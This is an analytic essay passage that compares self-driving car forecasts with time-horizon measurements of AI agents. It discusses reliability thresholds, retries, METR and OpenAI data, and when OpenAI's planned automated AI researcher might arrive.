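A company that can choose its agent's tasks, and can tell in advance which third of them the agent always gets right, could hand over those tasks now, much as Waymo opened in Phoenix long before its cars could drive in snow. It would first have to test the agent more than six times on each task, because an agent with a true success rate of only 61 percent on a task would still succeed six times in a row about one time in 20.

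Being able to check answers changes the calculation even more. In Ord's model, each mistake is final. But if a program has a test that reliably recognizes a correct answer, an agent that succeeds half the time can try again, and ten independent attempts give a 99.9 percent chance that at least one works. Reaching that reliability without retries would take more than nine doublings of the agent's time horizon, whereas ten attempts only multiply the computing bill by ten. Retrying doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails or work that has no such test. It also doesn't help with driving, because a car can't go through an intersection ten times and keep the best attempt.

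### Is driving a special case?

Christiano, who lost his bets on driverless taxis, thinks people overgeneralize from driving when they conclude that poor reliability will hold back AI everywhere. He argues that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even for humans. Most of it is easy, but a driver has to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous moments. Software engineers can write tests and reconsider their work before it has consequences, and the unusual moments they face are more often opportunities than hazards. With cars, he underestimated the gap between "pretty good" and good enough, and he still expects that gap to appear throughout machine learning.

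He also noticed that people working on self-driving cars had been more skeptical than he was, whereas the AI researchers he most respected thought his AI forecast was too low. In 2023 he had estimated about a 30 percent chance that AI as economically important as cheap simulations of human experts would arrive by July 2033.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to him that summer with a more general explanation of delay. A technology seems on track to solve the main obstacle to some application, but solving it exposes many smaller problems that must also be solved before the application is usable. He agreed that driving errors are unusually deadly, but thought the gap between clean academic benchmarks and the real world appears in many applications. He expected AI to work as an increasingly sophisticated assistant long before it could replace a worker outright.

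The evidence from 2026 supports Christiano on the pace of progress. Horizons on checkable software tasks grew from hours to about a week in a year, with no sign of the slowdown that Waymo's disengagement rate showed after 2016. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress has accelerated mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That is roughly what Christiano's argument predicts, though he stressed that engineers can check the work, while Epoch AI stresses that checkable answers make models easier to train.

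Real work looks more like Barak's description. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. In METR's November update, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of them useful. According to Faisal, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Ho uses email to illustrate some of the smaller problems. Models can write a good email in seconds, but they usually don't know what the sender agreed to in a conversation last week.

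OpenAI's figures for its own researchers give some support to each side. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November 18, its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October without help, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by task, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding for the software that runs finished models. Although a 79 percent success rate would be far too low for a safety driver, the agents did better at watching training runs, which requires vigilance, than at this coding. Christiano's distinction between vigilance and engineering therefore doesn't predict which tasks are easiest.

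Estimates of how fast OpenAI's agents improved depend on the model of failure. If the failure rate is constant, the rise in success from 23 to 46 percent in seven months means the horizon grew 1.9-fold, doubling every 7.6 months. With METR's curve and a slope of 0.6, it grew 3.4-fold, doubling every 4 months. The same two percentages can therefore support the claim that progress on real work lags far behind the benchmark trend or that it nearly keeps up.

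The author and investor Ramez Naam argues for the first of these. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80-percent-success horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. By Faisal's account, the companies' figures were about 16 and 9 minutes. Naam lists three objections he has received: the general capability index he used for the conversion may be unsuitable, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and employees may give agents tasks that nobody could do. The last could matter a lot, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 80 percent. It is less likely to explain all of a gap this large.

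Barak's forecast about assistants has held up best. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with one of two AI models to help. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. Newer models can therefore save the researcher supervising them nearly half the time on a task of this kind, even though they can't yet do the researcher's whole job. It is unclear how long this supervised stage will last. Tesla's owners have supervised their cars for more than a decade, but software agents are improving much faster than those cars did.

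### What to specify before extrapolating

Most of the driving forecasts left out the same few things, and a forecaster can write them down before drawing a line.

- **The link between the metric and the decision.** Someone has to act differently when the number reaches a certain value. Waymo opened its service with a disengagement rate far short of what forecasters thought it needed.
- **The threshold.** It should come from people doing the same work under the same conditions. METR's human testers succeeded at only about half of the hour-long tasks, in some cases because they lacked the expertise or gave up, so a perfect score is the wrong standard.
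- **The reliability required, and over what length of work.** This depends on what a mistake costs and whether anyone can catch it in time. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent adds about two years at a 7-month doubling.
- **The conditions that have to stay fixed.** These include the mix of tasks, the scoring and the amount of human help. Waymo's rate fell by three quarters in 2021 when it changed its vehicle and its streets.
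- **Who may say yes.** A regulator, an insurer or a customer may want evidence that the metric doesn't supply, and may withdraw permission later, as California did with Cruise.

OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a good test case because it has a date and the company publishes relevant data. In September, two months before OpenAI's report on agents' success rates, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met an earlier goal of building an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

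That definition sets no standard for reliability. A month later, the agents were completing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Both statements can be true, since an intern has a supervisor and "can" doesn't mean "usually does", but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the goal.

OpenAI's 2028 goal has a similar gap. The company wants an AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), but it hasn't specified how large a project the system must finish or how often. Judging from the 46 percent, the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's agents was roughly two and a half hours in October. Seventeen months later, in March 2028, it would be about 12 hours if it doubled every 7.6 months, or about 45 hours if it doubled every 4 months. If the system must complete a three-month project of 500 working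 hours unaided half the time, it would reach that threshold in August 2031 at the slower rate or spring 2029 at the faster one. If a supervisor may correct the system every day, the goal looks easy to meet by March 2028. The choice of threshold moves the date by years, as the choice between crashes and deaths did for cars.

The conditions probably won't stay fixed either, because better research agents may speed up their own development, whereas a better self-driving car doesn't help much to design the next one. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a "naive extrapolation" from this puts full recursive self-improvement,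 in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

The feedback is a reason to expect OpenAI's date to come sooner than a constant doubling time implies. But one year of faster progress is little data, like the single fourfold gain that led WonderHowTo to expect human-level driving by 2019. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

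Unlike Waymo, which needed California's approval to remove the safety driver, OpenAI will decide for itself whether its automated researcher is good enough to use. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company has also written that whether to proceed toward rapid self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. It could therefore have a capable automated researcher by March 2028 and still keep people in charge of what the system works on.
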